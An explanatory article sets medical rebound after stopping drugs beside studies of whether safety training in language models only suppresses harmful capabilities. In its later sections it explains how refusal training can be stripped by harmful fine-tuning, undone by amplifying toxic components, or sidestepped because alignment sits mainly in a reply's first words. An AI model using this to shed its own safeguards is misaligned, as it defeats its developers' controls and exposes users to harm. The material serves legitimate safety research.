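# Counteracting versus removing harmful capabilities in AI models, and the risk of rebound

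## What is the difference between counteracting a capability and removing it?

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large collection of writing. Some of that writing covers things the model's developer does not want to help anyone do, such as making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. The developer can either counteract the resulting harmful capability or remove it. Counteracting leaves the capability in place and opposes it with a second influence, usually extra training that makes the model refuse. Removal eliminates the capability, so that getting it back takes about as much effort as learning it for the first time.

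The difference matters when a safeguard fails, because a capability that a developer has only counteracted is still in the model. Doctors have long known that some patients who stop taking a drug that counteracts their symptoms end up worse than they were before they took it, an effect called rebound. Whether something similar happens in language models has to be tested by experiment.

Anaesthetists face the same choice when they reverse rocuronium, a drug they often give during surgery to paralyse muscles. Rocuronium occupies the receptors where acetylcholine, the chemical signal from the nerves, would normally attach. Two drugs can help the patient move and breathe again afterwards. Neostigmine blocks the enzyme that breaks acetylcholine down, so acetylcholine builds up and outcompetes the rocuronium still in the body for the receptors. Sugammadex, a ring-shaped molecule, encloses rocuronium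 molecules in the blood, and the body passes them out in the urine.

Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *In-depth exploration of sugammadex and novel neuromuscular blockade antagonists*, collected trials comparing sugammadex with neostigmine. Patients with a moderate block typically recovered in 1.4 to 1.8 minutes with sugammadex and 6.7 to 18.6 minutes with neostigmine. Recovery from a deep block took 2.2 to 4.5 minutes with sugammadex and 49 to 90 minutes with neostigmine. Some of the reviewers work for a drug company, though the figures come from published randomised trials. The gap is so wide for a deep block because there is a limit to how much neostigmine can do. *Is lower-dose sugammadex a cost-saving strategy for reversal of deep neuromuscular block?* explains that neostigmine can only preserve the acetylcholine that the nerves release, so a larger dose adds nothing once the enzyme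 that breaks acetylcholine down is fully blocked. Sugammadex is limited by its dose instead, because it inactivates the relaxant one molecule for one, according to *Recent advances in neuromuscular block during anesthesia*, and too small a dose leaves some rocuronium free.

Suppose a developer does not want a model to explain how to make a biological weapon. The developer can train the finished model on examples of refusing such requests, which is the neostigmine approach, or remove the relevant texts from the training data before training starts. In the closing discussion of *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe this kind of data cleaning as effective but too expensive for what it achieves, though they did not test it. Data cleaning is only loosely comparable to sugammadex, because it keeps the capability from forming, while sugammadex removes a drug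 that is already acting.

### Kinds of antagonism

In pharmacology, an agonist is a substance that activates a receptor, and an antagonist is one that opposes the agonist's effect. *Two Main Classes of Receptor Ligands in Pharmacology*, a university study guide, distinguishes several ways an antagonist can do this.

A competitive antagonist binds to the same site as the agonist and stops it from binding. Beta blockers do this to noradrenaline, which is why they keep the heart rate down during exercise. Enough extra agonist will displace the antagonist and restore the full effect. Neostigmine reverses rocuronium this way, by raising the amount of acetylcholine until it displaces the rocuronium.

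Some antagonists bind to the receptor so tightly that no amount of agonist can dislodge them. Even a block this strong doesn't remove the agonist, which still activates any free receptors. Similarly, a safeguard in an AI model may be very difficult to undo while the capability it blocks remains intact.

Functional antagonism, which the study guide calls physiological antagonism, works through a different receptor or pathway. Histamine lowers blood pressure by widening blood vessels, while adrenaline raises it by narrowing them through its own receptors. If both are given, blood pressure may end up near normal even though both are still having strong, opposing effects.

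The closest pharmacology comes to removal is chemical antagonism, in which the antagonist binds the other substance directly and leaves the receptor alone. Phosphate binders, which kidney patients take, form a complex with quinolone antibiotics and make them less effective, so patients have to take the two drugs hours apart. Sugammadex works this way too, as does protamine, which neutralises the blood thinner heparin because the two carry opposite charges.

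Refusal training most closely resembles functional antagonism if the capability survives the training and something separate holds it back. Those conditions concern what happens inside the model and need their own evidence. Models have no receptors, so the pharmacological terms are useful here only for distinguishing how strong the opposition is from whether the capability it opposes still exists.

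### How a model acquires abilities and refusals

A model gains most of its capabilities in pretraining, the first stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce a penalty equal to −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually followed. The penalty rises from about 0.7 when p is 0.5 to about 4.6 when p is 0.01, so confident mistakes are penalized most. Reducing the average penalty over an enormous body of text teaches the model grammar and facts, along with whatever dangerous knowledge the text contains.

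Pretraining produces a base model, which has not yet had any safety training. The base model continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions like it.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are prompts paired with good responses, and the penalty is the same as before but applies to the response. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) attributes a model's basic ability to handle instructions in ordinary language to this stage. It describes safety fine-tuning as a special case in which the developer restricts the data to demonstrations of refusal and examples filtered by category of harm.

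Pretraining uses far more data than fine-tuning. In one experiment, Ji and colleagues took versions of a small model pretrained on 2 to 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and fine-tuned them on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of the desired behaviour.

Preference training uses human judgements instead of example answers. People compare or rank several responses to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the loop that follows: the language model produces a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. If the raters preferred a polite refusal to a working recipe for poison, refusals score well and become more common. This process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

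Both methods make the text of a refusal more probable after a harmful request. An aligned model is a base model trained in this way to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Neither the penalty nor the reward depends on what the model could produce if it did not refuse. The training objective alone therefore does not determine whether the harmful knowledge fades as a side effect.

### Capability, tendency and safeguard

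*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and contrasts capabilities with propensities, or behavioural tendencies. Its example is a model that could teach somebody to develop a bioweapon but refrains.

Capabilities and tendencies need different measurements. To test a capability, an evaluator looks for the model's best performance. A tendency shows only across a range of circumstances, so *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes using standing instructions to shift a model along a seven-step scale, from −3 to +3, and scoring its responses along the way. The tendency that matters most here is what a model does unasked, such as inserting a security hole into code when the user wanted only working code.

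A safeguard is anything that holds back a capability or a tendency. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) divides the relevant properties of a system into capabilities and propensities. It separately notes that a system with unintended goals might still be controllable with sufficient safety measures, and that what counts as sufficient depends on how capable the system is.

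A trained habit of refusing is both a safeguard and a tendency of the model, and it is stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned. A filter that screens the model's answers before the user sees them is outside the model. Switching it off leaves the model unchanged, so a filter cannot by itself make the model worse. Training away a refusal changes the model's parameters, and the result could differ from the model that existed before it was trained to refuse.

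### Partial return, reversion and rebound

Here, a stripped model means an aligned model whose safety behaviour someone has disabled or trained away. Its harmful behaviour can return to a level below the base model's (partial return), equal to it (reversion), or above it (rebound).

Suppose a tester puts 100 harmful requests to each model, and the base model gives 60 harmful answers while the aligned model gives 5.

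| Outcome | Stripped model | Change from aligned model | Change from base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 35 | +30 | −25 |
| Reversion | 60 | +55 | 0 |
| Rebound | 80 | +75 | +20 |

If the stripped model is compared only with the aligned model, safety appears to collapse in every row, and only the last column distinguishes the rows. The ratio (S − A) / (B − A) gives the same information, where S, A and B are the scores of the stripped, aligned and base models. It is 0.55 for the partial return, 1 for reversion and 1.36 for rebound.

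Medicine mostly uses "rebound" in this sense. *Dependence, withdrawal and rebound of CNS drugs* (Lerner and Klein, 2019), a review of drugs that act on the central nervous system, defines it as a recurrence of the treated symptoms "more severe than before the treatment". The review distinguishes rebound from relapse, in which the illness itself comes back, and from new symptoms that appear when a drug is stopped. But a passage on sedatives that the review quotes with approval uses the word more loosely, for the burst of unopposed activity after the drug stops, without comparing it with the level before treatment.

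Machine-learning papers often use "rebound" in a different sense. Ji and colleagues use it for their finding that the more thoroughly they had aligned a model, the faster it moved back towards its pretrained behaviour under harmful fine-tuning. Suppose two aligned models score 5 and 20 on the invented scale. After the same 200 harmful training examples, the first scores 55 and the second 50. The first model was more aligned, but it has moved further and ended up worse. Ji and colleagues would call this rebound, even though neither model has reached the base model's 60.

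Their formal definitions support the same reading. They call it "inverse alignment" when a small amount of further training brings an aligned model to within a small distance of the base model. A model that had gone far past the base model would not meet this definition. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) also uses "rebound" for a faster return to pretrained behaviour. Here, rebound means only overshoot past the level before treatment or before safety training. What these papers describe counts as reversion, or as partial return if it stops short of that level.

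To detect rebound, a researcher has to compare the stripped model with both the base model and the aligned model, using the same requests and scoring. Indirect signs are weaker evidence. Ji and colleagues saw safety scores fall quickly under harmful fine-tuning and then level off, and took this as a sign that the model was close to its pretrained state. That interpretation is reasonable, but a curve can also flatten because the score is nearing the end of its scale or because the model has little left to learn from the new data.

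A base model does not change with time, so anyone who has a copy can run it again years later as a baseline. Doctors seldom have such a good baseline. When a patient gets worse after stopping a drug, the cause may be withdrawal or the natural course of the original illness, and *The neuropsychopharmacology of treatment discontinuation* treats telling them apart as an open measurement problem.

A stripped model can score higher than the base model for reasons other than rebound. With 100 requests per model, chance alone can easily put two equally harmful models ten points apart, so a stripped model at 65 against a base model at 60 is not evidence of rebound. The base model may also score low because it is bad at answering questions, in which case a stripped model could overtake it because it was trained to follow instructions. And if someone stripped the model by training it on harmful examples,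 those examples may themselves have made it more harmful. Giving the base model the same harmful training tests for this. If its score also rises from 60 to 80, the earlier safety training did not cause the overshoot.

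## Why do some drugs cause a rebound when they are stopped?

A drug causes a rebound when the body changes to oppose it during treatment and the change outlasts the drug. Blood pressure, stomach acidity and many other quantities stay within a fairly narrow range because cells counteract shifts away from it. If a drug holds one of these quantities down for weeks, the cells that regulate it may change in ways that raise it again. Once the drug is gone, nothing offsets these changes, so the quantity can stay above its pre-treatment level until they fade.

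During treatment, adaptation appears as tolerance, meaning that the same dose has less effect than it did at first. This adaptation often involves receptors. A cell may respond to a blocking drug by making more of the blocked receptors (upregulation), or by reacting more strongly to each molecule that gets through. Either change leaves the tissue supersensitive, so an ordinary amount of the natural signal has an exaggerated effect once the drug is gone. Drugs that activate a receptor tend to cause the opposite change, in which the cell removes receptors from its surface.

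Receptor numbers can change within hours. In one experiment in *β-blockers Reverse Agonist-Induced β2-AR Downregulation Regardless of Their Signaling Profile*, human cells lost about 40% of their β2 receptors after three hours of exposure to a synthetic relative of adrenaline, and adding beta blockers restored the lost receptors. The experiment lasted only a few hours, so it can't test the usual explanation of rebound after beta blockers, which is that long treatment raises receptor numbers above normal.

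Cells can also adapt further along the pathway, beyond the receptor. Opioids reduce the production of cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule inside cells. *A Balancing Act*, a paper on opioid strategy, attributes some opioid tolerance to a gradual rise in cyclic AMP, which opposes the drug even when the receptors are intact.

### A worked example

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Let y be the severity of a symptom:

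y = b − u + a

Here b is the untreated level, u is the drug's effect and a is the adaptation. The adaptation changes over time according to

da/dt = k(gu − a)

where g is the share of the drug's effect that the body eventually offsets and k sets how quickly it does so. Take b = 10, u = 6, g = 0.5 and k = 0.1 per day.

At the start of treatment there is no adaptation, so y falls from 10 to 4. The adaptation then rises towards gu, which is 3. It reaches 1.5 after a week and about 2.9 after a month, by which time y has risen to almost 7. The patient has become tolerant and now gets only half the original benefit.

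Suppose the patient then stops suddenly. The drug's effect drops to zero at once but the adaptation is still 3, so the symptom y jumps to 13. The adaptation then decays exponentially, halving about every 7 days (ln 2 / k), which brings the symptom to 11.5 after a week and 10.7 after two. A patient who restarts the drug on the worst day will see the symptom drop immediately from 13 to 7, and could easily conclude that the illness still needs treating.

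If the drug fades gradually, the adaptation has time to fade with it. Let the drug's effect decline as 6e^(−λt), where λ is the rate of decline and t is the number of days since the last dose. The symptom passes 10 only if the adaptation ever exceeds the drug's remaining effect. Solving the equation shows that this never happens when λ is at most k(1 − g), or 0.05 per day, which means a half-life of about 14 days or longer.

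| Half-life of the drug's effect | Highest level of y after stopping | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (sudden stop) | 13 | Immediately |
| 3 days | 11.1 | About day 10 |
| 7 days | 10.4 | About day 20 |
| 14 days or more | Never passes 10 | – |

The rebound after a slower fade is smaller and later, so a doctor who checked only in the first few days would miss it. The 14-day threshold depends on how completely the body adapts. If g were 1, so that the body eventually cancelled all of the drug's effect, there would be some rebound however slowly the drug faded, though a slow enough fade would make it tiny.

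### Published models of tolerance

Pharmacologists use feedback models of this general kind to describe real measurements. Gabrielsson and Peletier (2008), in *A Flexible Nonlinear Feedback System That Captures Diverse Patterns of Adaptation*, analysed a family in which the body's response R generates a moderator M, and the moderator slows the production of R:

dR/dt = kin/M − kout·R

dM/dt = ktol(R − M)

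The constants kin and kout set how fast the body produces and loses the response, and ktol sets how fast the moderator follows the response. A drug can act on either production or loss.

Suppose the response (R) and the moderator (M) are both normally at 100, and a drug cuts production of the response to a quarter. If the moderator changes slowly, the response first drops towards 25. The moderator then declines too, which lets production recover somewhat, and both settle at 50. When the drug stops abruptly, the response rises towards 200 because the moderator is still at half its normal level. The moderator then recovers and brings the response back to 100.

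In the simpler model, the rebound equaled the benefit lost to tolerance. Here the patient loses 25 points of benefit and may then overshoot by nearly 100, so tolerance is not always a good guide to the size of the rebound.

In this model, rebound depends mostly on the ratio of ktol to kout. Gabrielsson and Peletier showed that rebound is largest when the moderator is slow compared with the response, and that it disappears when the moderator is fast enough. They also found that removing the drug quickly tends to cause a large rebound, while removing it gradually tends to suppress rebound.

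Gabrielsson and Peletier fitted a model to measurements from living subjects. One experimental compound, with a half-life of only one to two minutes, lowered fatty acids in the blood. Shortly after the infusion ended, the fatty acids rose well past their starting level. A second compound, which acted on the brain's electrical activity, cleared more slowly, with a half-life of 17 minutes. It produced tolerance but no rebound. They simulated the same system with the drug vanishing at once and concluded that its slow clearance had obscured the rebound.

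A good fit doesn't establish the mechanism, however. The second compound worked by slowing loss, but a model in which it increased production fitted as well as the correct one.

*A mathematical analysis of rebound in a target-mediated drug disposition model* similarly concludes that slow feedback will generally produce a rebound when a drug binds tightly to its target. One of its examples is efalizumab, an antibody used to treat psoriasis. The simulation overshot to about 140% of the starting level when feedback was included, but showed no rebound when feedback was switched off and everything else about the drug stayed the same.

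### Clonidine and beta blockers

Clonidine lowers blood pressure by activating receptors that restrain the release of noradrenaline. In rats, long exposure reduces the number of these receptors, according to *Hypertensive Crisis in a Pediatric Patient Experiencing Clonidine Withdrawal*. A patient who stops abruptly may then have too little restraint on noradrenaline, and a surge of it can raise blood pressure to dangerous levels. *The use of attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder medications in cardiac disease* reports that this withdrawal syndrome occurs in about half of clonidine users, but the figure comes from small samples and could be quite inaccurate.

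Some people with normal blood pressure take clonidine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. If their blood pressure rises sharply after they stop taking it, the cause can't be earlier hypertension returning.

That distinction is harder to draw with beta blockers. In a review of antidepressant treatment, Pies (2012) notes that patients with ischaemic heart disease, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood, can deteriorate suddenly when they stop the drug. The drug had been reducing the strain on hearts that were already diseased, so losing that protection would cause some deterioration even if the body had not adapted.

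### Stomach acid in healthy volunteers

Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a drug to people who don't have the illness it treats. In *Proton-Pump Inhibitor Therapy Induces Acid-Related Symptoms in Healthy Volunteers After Withdrawal*, Reimer, Sondergaard and colleagues (2009) did this with esomeprazole, a proton-pump inhibitor that doctors prescribe for heartburn. They randomly assigned 120 healthy volunteers to either 12 weeks of placebo or 8 weeks of esomeprazole followed by 4 weeks of placebo. The volunteers didn't know which pills they were taking or when the drug had stopped.

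During the last four weeks, 26 of 59 people (44%) in the esomeprazole group had at least one noteworthy episode of heartburn, acid regurgitation or indigestion, compared with 9 of 59 (15%) in the placebo group. In the final week, the figures were 21% and 2%. The symptoms were mild to moderate, and the difference in average scores was modest. The excess still meets the strict definition of rebound, because the volunteers had no acid-related illness that could return and the placebo group shows how often such symptoms would have occurred anyway.

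The likely mechanism involves gastrin, a hormone that stimulates acid production. When a drug suppresses acid for a long time, the stomach releases more gastrin, which causes certain cells in the stomach lining to grow or become more active. Those cells promote acid secretion, and these changes last for a while after the drug has gone. Reimer and colleagues found that gastrin had returned to normal by the final week while a blood marker of the cells' activity was still raised, but they did not measure acid directly. Other studies have, and Namikawa and Björnsson (2024), in *Rebound Acid Hypersecretion after Withdrawal of Long-Term Proton Pump Inhibitor (PPI) Treatment*, report that stimulated acid secretion was significantly higher after stopping than before treatment.

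Timing explains some of the conflicting results. According to *The Enterochromaffin-like [ECL] Cell*, early investigators measured acid too soon and so believed these drugs caused no rebound. The drug's effect lingers, so excess acid became detectable only after about two weeks. *Sustained efficacy following resolution of frequent heartburn with an over-the-counter regimen* covers two randomised trials in which people with frequent heartburn took esomeprazole for 14 days. They had more heartburn-free days in the week after treatment than before it. This doesn't rule out rebound, because treatment was short and the one-week follow-up may have ended before any rebound began.

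Stronger counter-evidence comes from patients treated for an inflamed gullet for four or eight weeks. After they healed, researchers switched some of them to placebo and followed them for two months. *Problems Associated with Deprescribing of Proton Pump Inhibitors* reports no sign that their heartburn became worse than it had been at the start. Perhaps extra acid makes little difference to someone who already had severe heartburn, while a healthy volunteer notices it. The volunteer trial shows that stopping the drug can cause symptoms, but not how often patients end up worse than before treatment.

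### Bone loss after denosumab

Denosumab treats osteoporosis by blocking RANKL, a signal that activates the cells that break down bone. According to *Postmenopausal Osteoporosis*, the precursors of those cells accumulate in a dormant state during treatment, and the rebound happens mainly because they become overactive when the drug wears off. Blood markers of bone breakdown then often rise above their levels before treatment.

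Bone density is a less certain case of rebound. According to *Postmenopausal Osteoporosis*, it typically returns to its pretreatment level within one or two years and sometimes falls below it. *Potent bisphosphonate therapy for preventing fractures after denosumab discontinuation in osteoporosis* describes losses that often exceed the earlier gains. But older people also lose bone without any drug, so a patient who ends up below the starting level several years later has not necessarily had a rebound. Identifying a rebound requires comparing treated patients with untreated people.

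*Mechanisms and management strategies for exacerbated bone loss following denosumab discontinuation* reports that, in the FREEDOM trial and its extension, the yearly rate of spinal fractures rose from 1.2 per 100 patients during denosumab treatment to 7.1 after stopping. The rate after stopping was about the same as in the placebo group, so for spinal fractures as a whole the result was reversion. However, among patients who had spinal fractures, 61% had more than one after stopping denosumab, compared with 39% after stopping placebo. This difference is only suggestive evidence of rebound, because it barely reached statistical significance (P = 0.049) and the researchers analysed it after the trial had ended.

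Bisphosphonates, another group of osteoporosis drugs, bind to bone mineral and keep working for months or years after the last dose, so their effect fades gradually, like that of the slowest drug in the worked example. Doctors can use one to protect bone after a patient stops denosumab. *Multiple Spontaneous Vertebral Fractures in a Younger Post-menopausal Woman Upon Stopping Denosumab* describes a review of nearly 800 patients' records in which those who took bisphosphonates afterwards had 93% fewer spinal fractures, though doctors had not assigned the treatment at random. In a less encouraging comparison, patients who had received more than six denosumab injections lost 7% of their bone density in the year after a bisphosphonate infusion, while those who had received six or fewer gained 1%. After longer treatment, the body may have adapted too much for a bisphosphonate to offset.

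### The dispute over antidepressants

Some people feel ill when they stop taking antidepressants. The guideline *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update* estimates that up to half of long-term users may have symptoms such as insomnia, nausea and dizziness, and that these are more common with drugs the body clears quickly. It is much less clear whether stopping also makes depression itself more likely to return.

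Andrews and colleagues (2011) argued that stopping antidepressants causes a rebound, in a meta-analysis that Pies examines in detail. They compared people who recovered from depression on a placebo and stayed on it with people who recovered on an antidepressant and then switched to a placebo. About 25% of the first group relapsed, compared with 42% to 56% of the second, depending on the type of drug. Relapse was also more common after drugs that cause larger increases in serotonin and noradrenaline in rodent brains. Andrews and colleagues took this as a sign that the brain had adapted to the drug and overshot when it was withdrawn.

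Pies objects that the two groups were not comparable. People who recover on a placebo may have been less ill to begin with, and nobody had randomly assigned patients to recover with or without a drug. Expectations also differed, because patients in the withdrawal trials knew they might be switched to a placebo. Pies also thinks the underlying theory, that serotonin and related chemicals directly control depression, is out of date.

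The meta-analysis contains a partial answer. Andrews and colleagues adjusted for how many patients had dropped out and how many previous episodes a trial required. When they left out the placebo group, the link between relapse and a drug's effect on noradrenaline remained, although the link with serotonin weakened. But these adjustments relied on averages for whole trials, so they could easily have missed differences in how ill the patients were.

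A higher relapse rate also isn't enough to show rebound. Symptoms count as a relapse once they cross a diagnostic threshold, whether they return to their old severity or exceed it. The higher rate could therefore mean that depression comes back sooner or more often after people stop the drug, without coming back worse. *Can loss of agency and oppositional perturbation associated with antidepressant monotherapy* presents the overshoot theory sympathetically but says that direct evidence for it is lacking.

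Two later studies followed patients as they came off antidepressants. In *Do withdrawal symptoms predict depression relapse after antidepressant cessation?*, 103 patients who had recovered from depression reduced their dose over an average of 50 days. About 29% had a withdrawal syndrome and 35% relapsed, but withdrawal symptoms predicted relapse poorly. *Low predictive power of clinical features for relapse prediction after antidepressant discontinuation* reports that symptoms increased after stopping by a similar amount in patients who later relapsed and in those who did not, while patients still on the drug showed no change. The early worsening seems to be a real effect of stopping, but it doesn't appear to determine whether depression returns.

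### The dispute over antipsychotics

Antipsychotics block dopamine receptors, and long treatment may make the brain more sensitive to dopamine. If so, some of the psychosis that follows withdrawal could be caused by the withdrawal itself. *Gradually tapering off antipsychotics* argues that trials may count this psychosis as relapse and so exaggerate the benefit of staying on the drug. It notes that relapse rates among people who stop and people who continue tend to converge after about three years, which may be how long the brain takes to readjust.

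Convergence has other possible explanations. The patients most prone to relapse may do so early, leaving a more resilient group behind, and some patients assigned to continue treatment will also relapse eventually.

If sensitivity to dopamine caused relapse, stopping the drug slowly should reduce the risk. *Absolute Receptor Occupancy, Not Rate of Decline, Predicts Relapse*, a reply to the psychiatrist Mark Horowitz, disputes that it does. In trials where patients stopped completely, the risk of relapse compared with continuing was 2.32 times as high after abrupt withdrawal and 3.27 times as high after gradual withdrawal. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to Horowitz's prediction. The reply suggests that Horowitz had used figures from trials of dose reduction, where the risk was 2.42 times as high after a sudden cut and almost unchanged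 (1.02) after a cut spread over 10 weeks. But patients in the gradual group finished on doses that were still high enough to work, so their results are weak evidence about stopping altogether.

*Systematic review and meta‐analysis of antipsychotic discontinuation in dementia* also found no effect of withdrawal speed. Stopping raised the risk of relapse by more than 50% whether patients stopped quickly or slowly. Supporters of slow tapering can reply that a taper lasting weeks is still too fast if the brain needs months or years to readjust. This reply is consistent with the models, but it also means the existing trials can't settle the matter. A cleaner test would follow people who had never had psychosis and took a dopamine-blocking drug for another reason, such as nausea.

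### Does tapering prevent rebound?

In the worked example, tapering works if the patient makes proportional cuts and waits for the adaptation to settle after each one. Halving the drug's effect from 6 to 3 raises y to 10, and y then falls to 8.5 as the adaptation shrinks. Further halvings don't raise y above 10, and very little adaptation is left by the time the patient stops. Three equal cuts, from 6 to 4, 2 and 0, work less well because the last one leaves an adaptation of 1 with nothing to oppose it, and y rises to 11.

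Hyperbolic tapering of antidepressants uses smaller reductions as the dose falls. Experts support it, but *Discontinuation of psychotropic medication* found no good evidence for it. The same review reports that tapering over one to three weeks causes fewer withdrawal symptoms than stopping abruptly, though few randomised studies have compared different schedules. Pies suggests tapering over two to six months, far longer than in most trials.

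A taper can also be too short to make a difference. Reimer and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which patients who came off proton-pump inhibitors over three weeks were no more successful than those who stopped at once. Their own volunteers still had symptoms four weeks after the last dose, and other researchers had found raised acid secretion after eight weeks or more. If the adaptation takes that long to fade, much of it will remain at the end of a three-week taper.

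Slower withdrawal also has a drawback, because the patient keeps taking the drug for longer. A taper can't prevent the original illness from returning. If y would be 10 without any drug, it will return to 10 even after a perfect taper.

### The conditions for rebound

Three conditions have to hold for a drug to cause a rebound in this way:

- The system must be able to adapt. With g set to zero in the worked example, the drug keeps its full effect throughout treatment and y returns to exactly 10 however suddenly the patient stops.
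- Adaptation must build up while the drug is present. A patient who stops after one day in the example has an adaptation of only about 0.3, compared with 3 after long treatment. Short courses of real drugs may fail this condition too, which would fit the absence of acid rebound in reflux patients who took a proton-pump inhibitor for five days.
- The adaptation must outlast the drug's effect, in the sense that at some point more of the adaptation is left than of the effect it opposes. It does not need to be permanent, or even to fade more slowly than the drug. The adaptation in the example has a half-life of about 7 days, yet a drug effect with a half-life of 10 days still leads to a slight rebound. At 14 days or more there is none.

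## Does safety training leave the harmful capability in place?

In the models that researchers have examined closely, safety training mostly leaves the harmful capability in place. Ordinary safety training changes how a model begins its reply to a harmful request much more than it changes what the model learned in pretraining. The evidence is strongest for small open models and for behaviour that takes no expertise, such as abusive language, and weaker for large recent models and for specialised knowledge.

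### Toxic language in a small model

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) traced what preference training did inside GPT-2 medium, a model with about 355 million parameters. They first found 128 components that make insults and obscenities more likely. Each component pushes the model towards certain words when a particular pattern appears in the model's internal activity.

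They then trained the model on pairs of continuations, one toxic and one harmless, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. An automated tool scored the model's responses to 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke abuse.

| Version of GPT-2 medium | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.453 |
| After preference training | 0.208 |
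| After researchers undid the bypass | 0.458 |

Training cut toxicity by more than half but hardly changed the toxic components. Every part of the trained model scored above 0.99 against its original, on a scale where 1 means that two sets of numbers point in exactly the same direction. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the model's internal activity, which then seldom matched the patterns that activate the toxic components. Lee and colleagues call this a bypass. To check this explanation, they made seven of the toxic components easier to activate, and the toxicity score rose to 0.458 without further training.

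The ratio (S − A) / (B − A) is 1.02 here, which is reversion. The score exceeds the original model's by 0.005, which is much too little to count as rebound. The close match with the original score is also less meaningful than it looks, because the researchers chose how strongly to amplify the components, and a stronger setting might have produced a higher score. The experiment shows that the components still work, but not where the model would have ended up if the effects of the training had simply vanished.

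*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a later study with Lee as a co-author, found that the bypass was only part of the explanation. The researchers took four models that had not had preference training and set the activity of the toxic components, and nothing else, to its level after that training. If the bypass fully explained the reduction in toxicity, this change would have lowered toxicity as much as the training did. It produced 24% of the reduction in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

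The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. Slightly more than half of the neurons came to push less towards toxic text and the others pushed more. The net effect was a reduction, partly because neurons that oppose toxicity became more active. The toxic components had again barely changed, so Yang and colleagues' results support the claim that training left them in place. But the results undermine the idea that a handful of components accounts for the behaviour, and with it the assumption that toxicity would be as easy to restore in a larger model as in GPT-2 medium.

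### What happens to factual knowledge

These results are weak evidence about dangerous knowledge, because swearing takes no expertise. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared how base models and their post-trained versions store facts. They used pairs of statements that differ in one detail, such as "Paris is in France" and "Seattle is in France". While a model processed the false statement, they replaced its internal activity with its activity from the true one, at one position and layer at a time, and recorded where this moved the model's verdict from false towards true.

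For Llama-3.1-8B, maps of where the base model and the fully trained model hold the relevant knowledge had a correlation of 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of facts. Copying activity from the base model into the trained model almost always had the expected effect, but copying it the other way often did not. Training apparently kept the old representations usable and added new ones.

These facts were harmless, however, and safety training isn't meant to suppress harmless facts. It might affect knowledge about poisons differently. The trained models had also learned to follow instructions and hold conversations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that training after pretraining erases knowledge in general.

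### The first few words of a reply

If the model still has the harmful knowledge, much of what stops it from using that knowledge is how its replies begin. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests. The aligned version of Llama began 96% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then started the base models' replies with similar openings and let the models continue.

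| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B | Harmful replies, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without any help, the two aligned models gave harmful replies 0% and 2.1% of the time. Starting a base model's reply with the first five words of a refusal was enough to make it look almost as safe as an aligned one. Refusals are common in ordinary writing, and a base model can already continue one that has begun.

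To see whether real safety training relies on this shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured how far the aligned and base models disagreed about each successive word of a harmful answer. The measure, called KL divergence, is

D = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

where p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the aligned and base models give to the word w, and the sum runs over all possible words. If only two words were possible and the models gave the first one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, D would be about 1.76. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.45 it would be about 0.005. In both model families, D was high for the first few words and much lower after that. Beyond the opening, the aligned model's predictions were close to those of its base model.

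The training data help explain this. People who write example refusals don't start to answer a harmful request and then stop halfway, so their examples don't train the model to stop partway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap, because it scores only what the model produces. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes the harmful continuation that would get a low score.

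### Why training concentrates on the opening

Work from 2026 attributes the pattern to how training adjusts the score of each word. The penalty for a word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it, and the resulting push on the word's score is proportional to 1 − p. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98. By the tenth word the refusal is well under way, so the base model might give the next word a probability of 0.95. The push is then only 0.05, and training changes the model little at that point.

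Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that if the base model gives every later word of a refusal a probability above 1 − ε, then at the start of training the probabilities at those positions respond to a change in the parameters by less than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. The training signal from the later words therefore approaches zero as ε does.

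Real models don't meet this condition. Lyu and colleagues found that the probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B rose steeply over the first few words but reached only about 0.5. With ε at 0.5, the limit is C, which rules nothing out. The theorem explains why the opening gets more of the training signal, but it doesn't imply that later words get none.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues give another reason in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (2026). The first word of a reply influences the prediction of every later word, so the parameters that shape it receive a training signal from many positions, while a late word contributes only to its own penalty.

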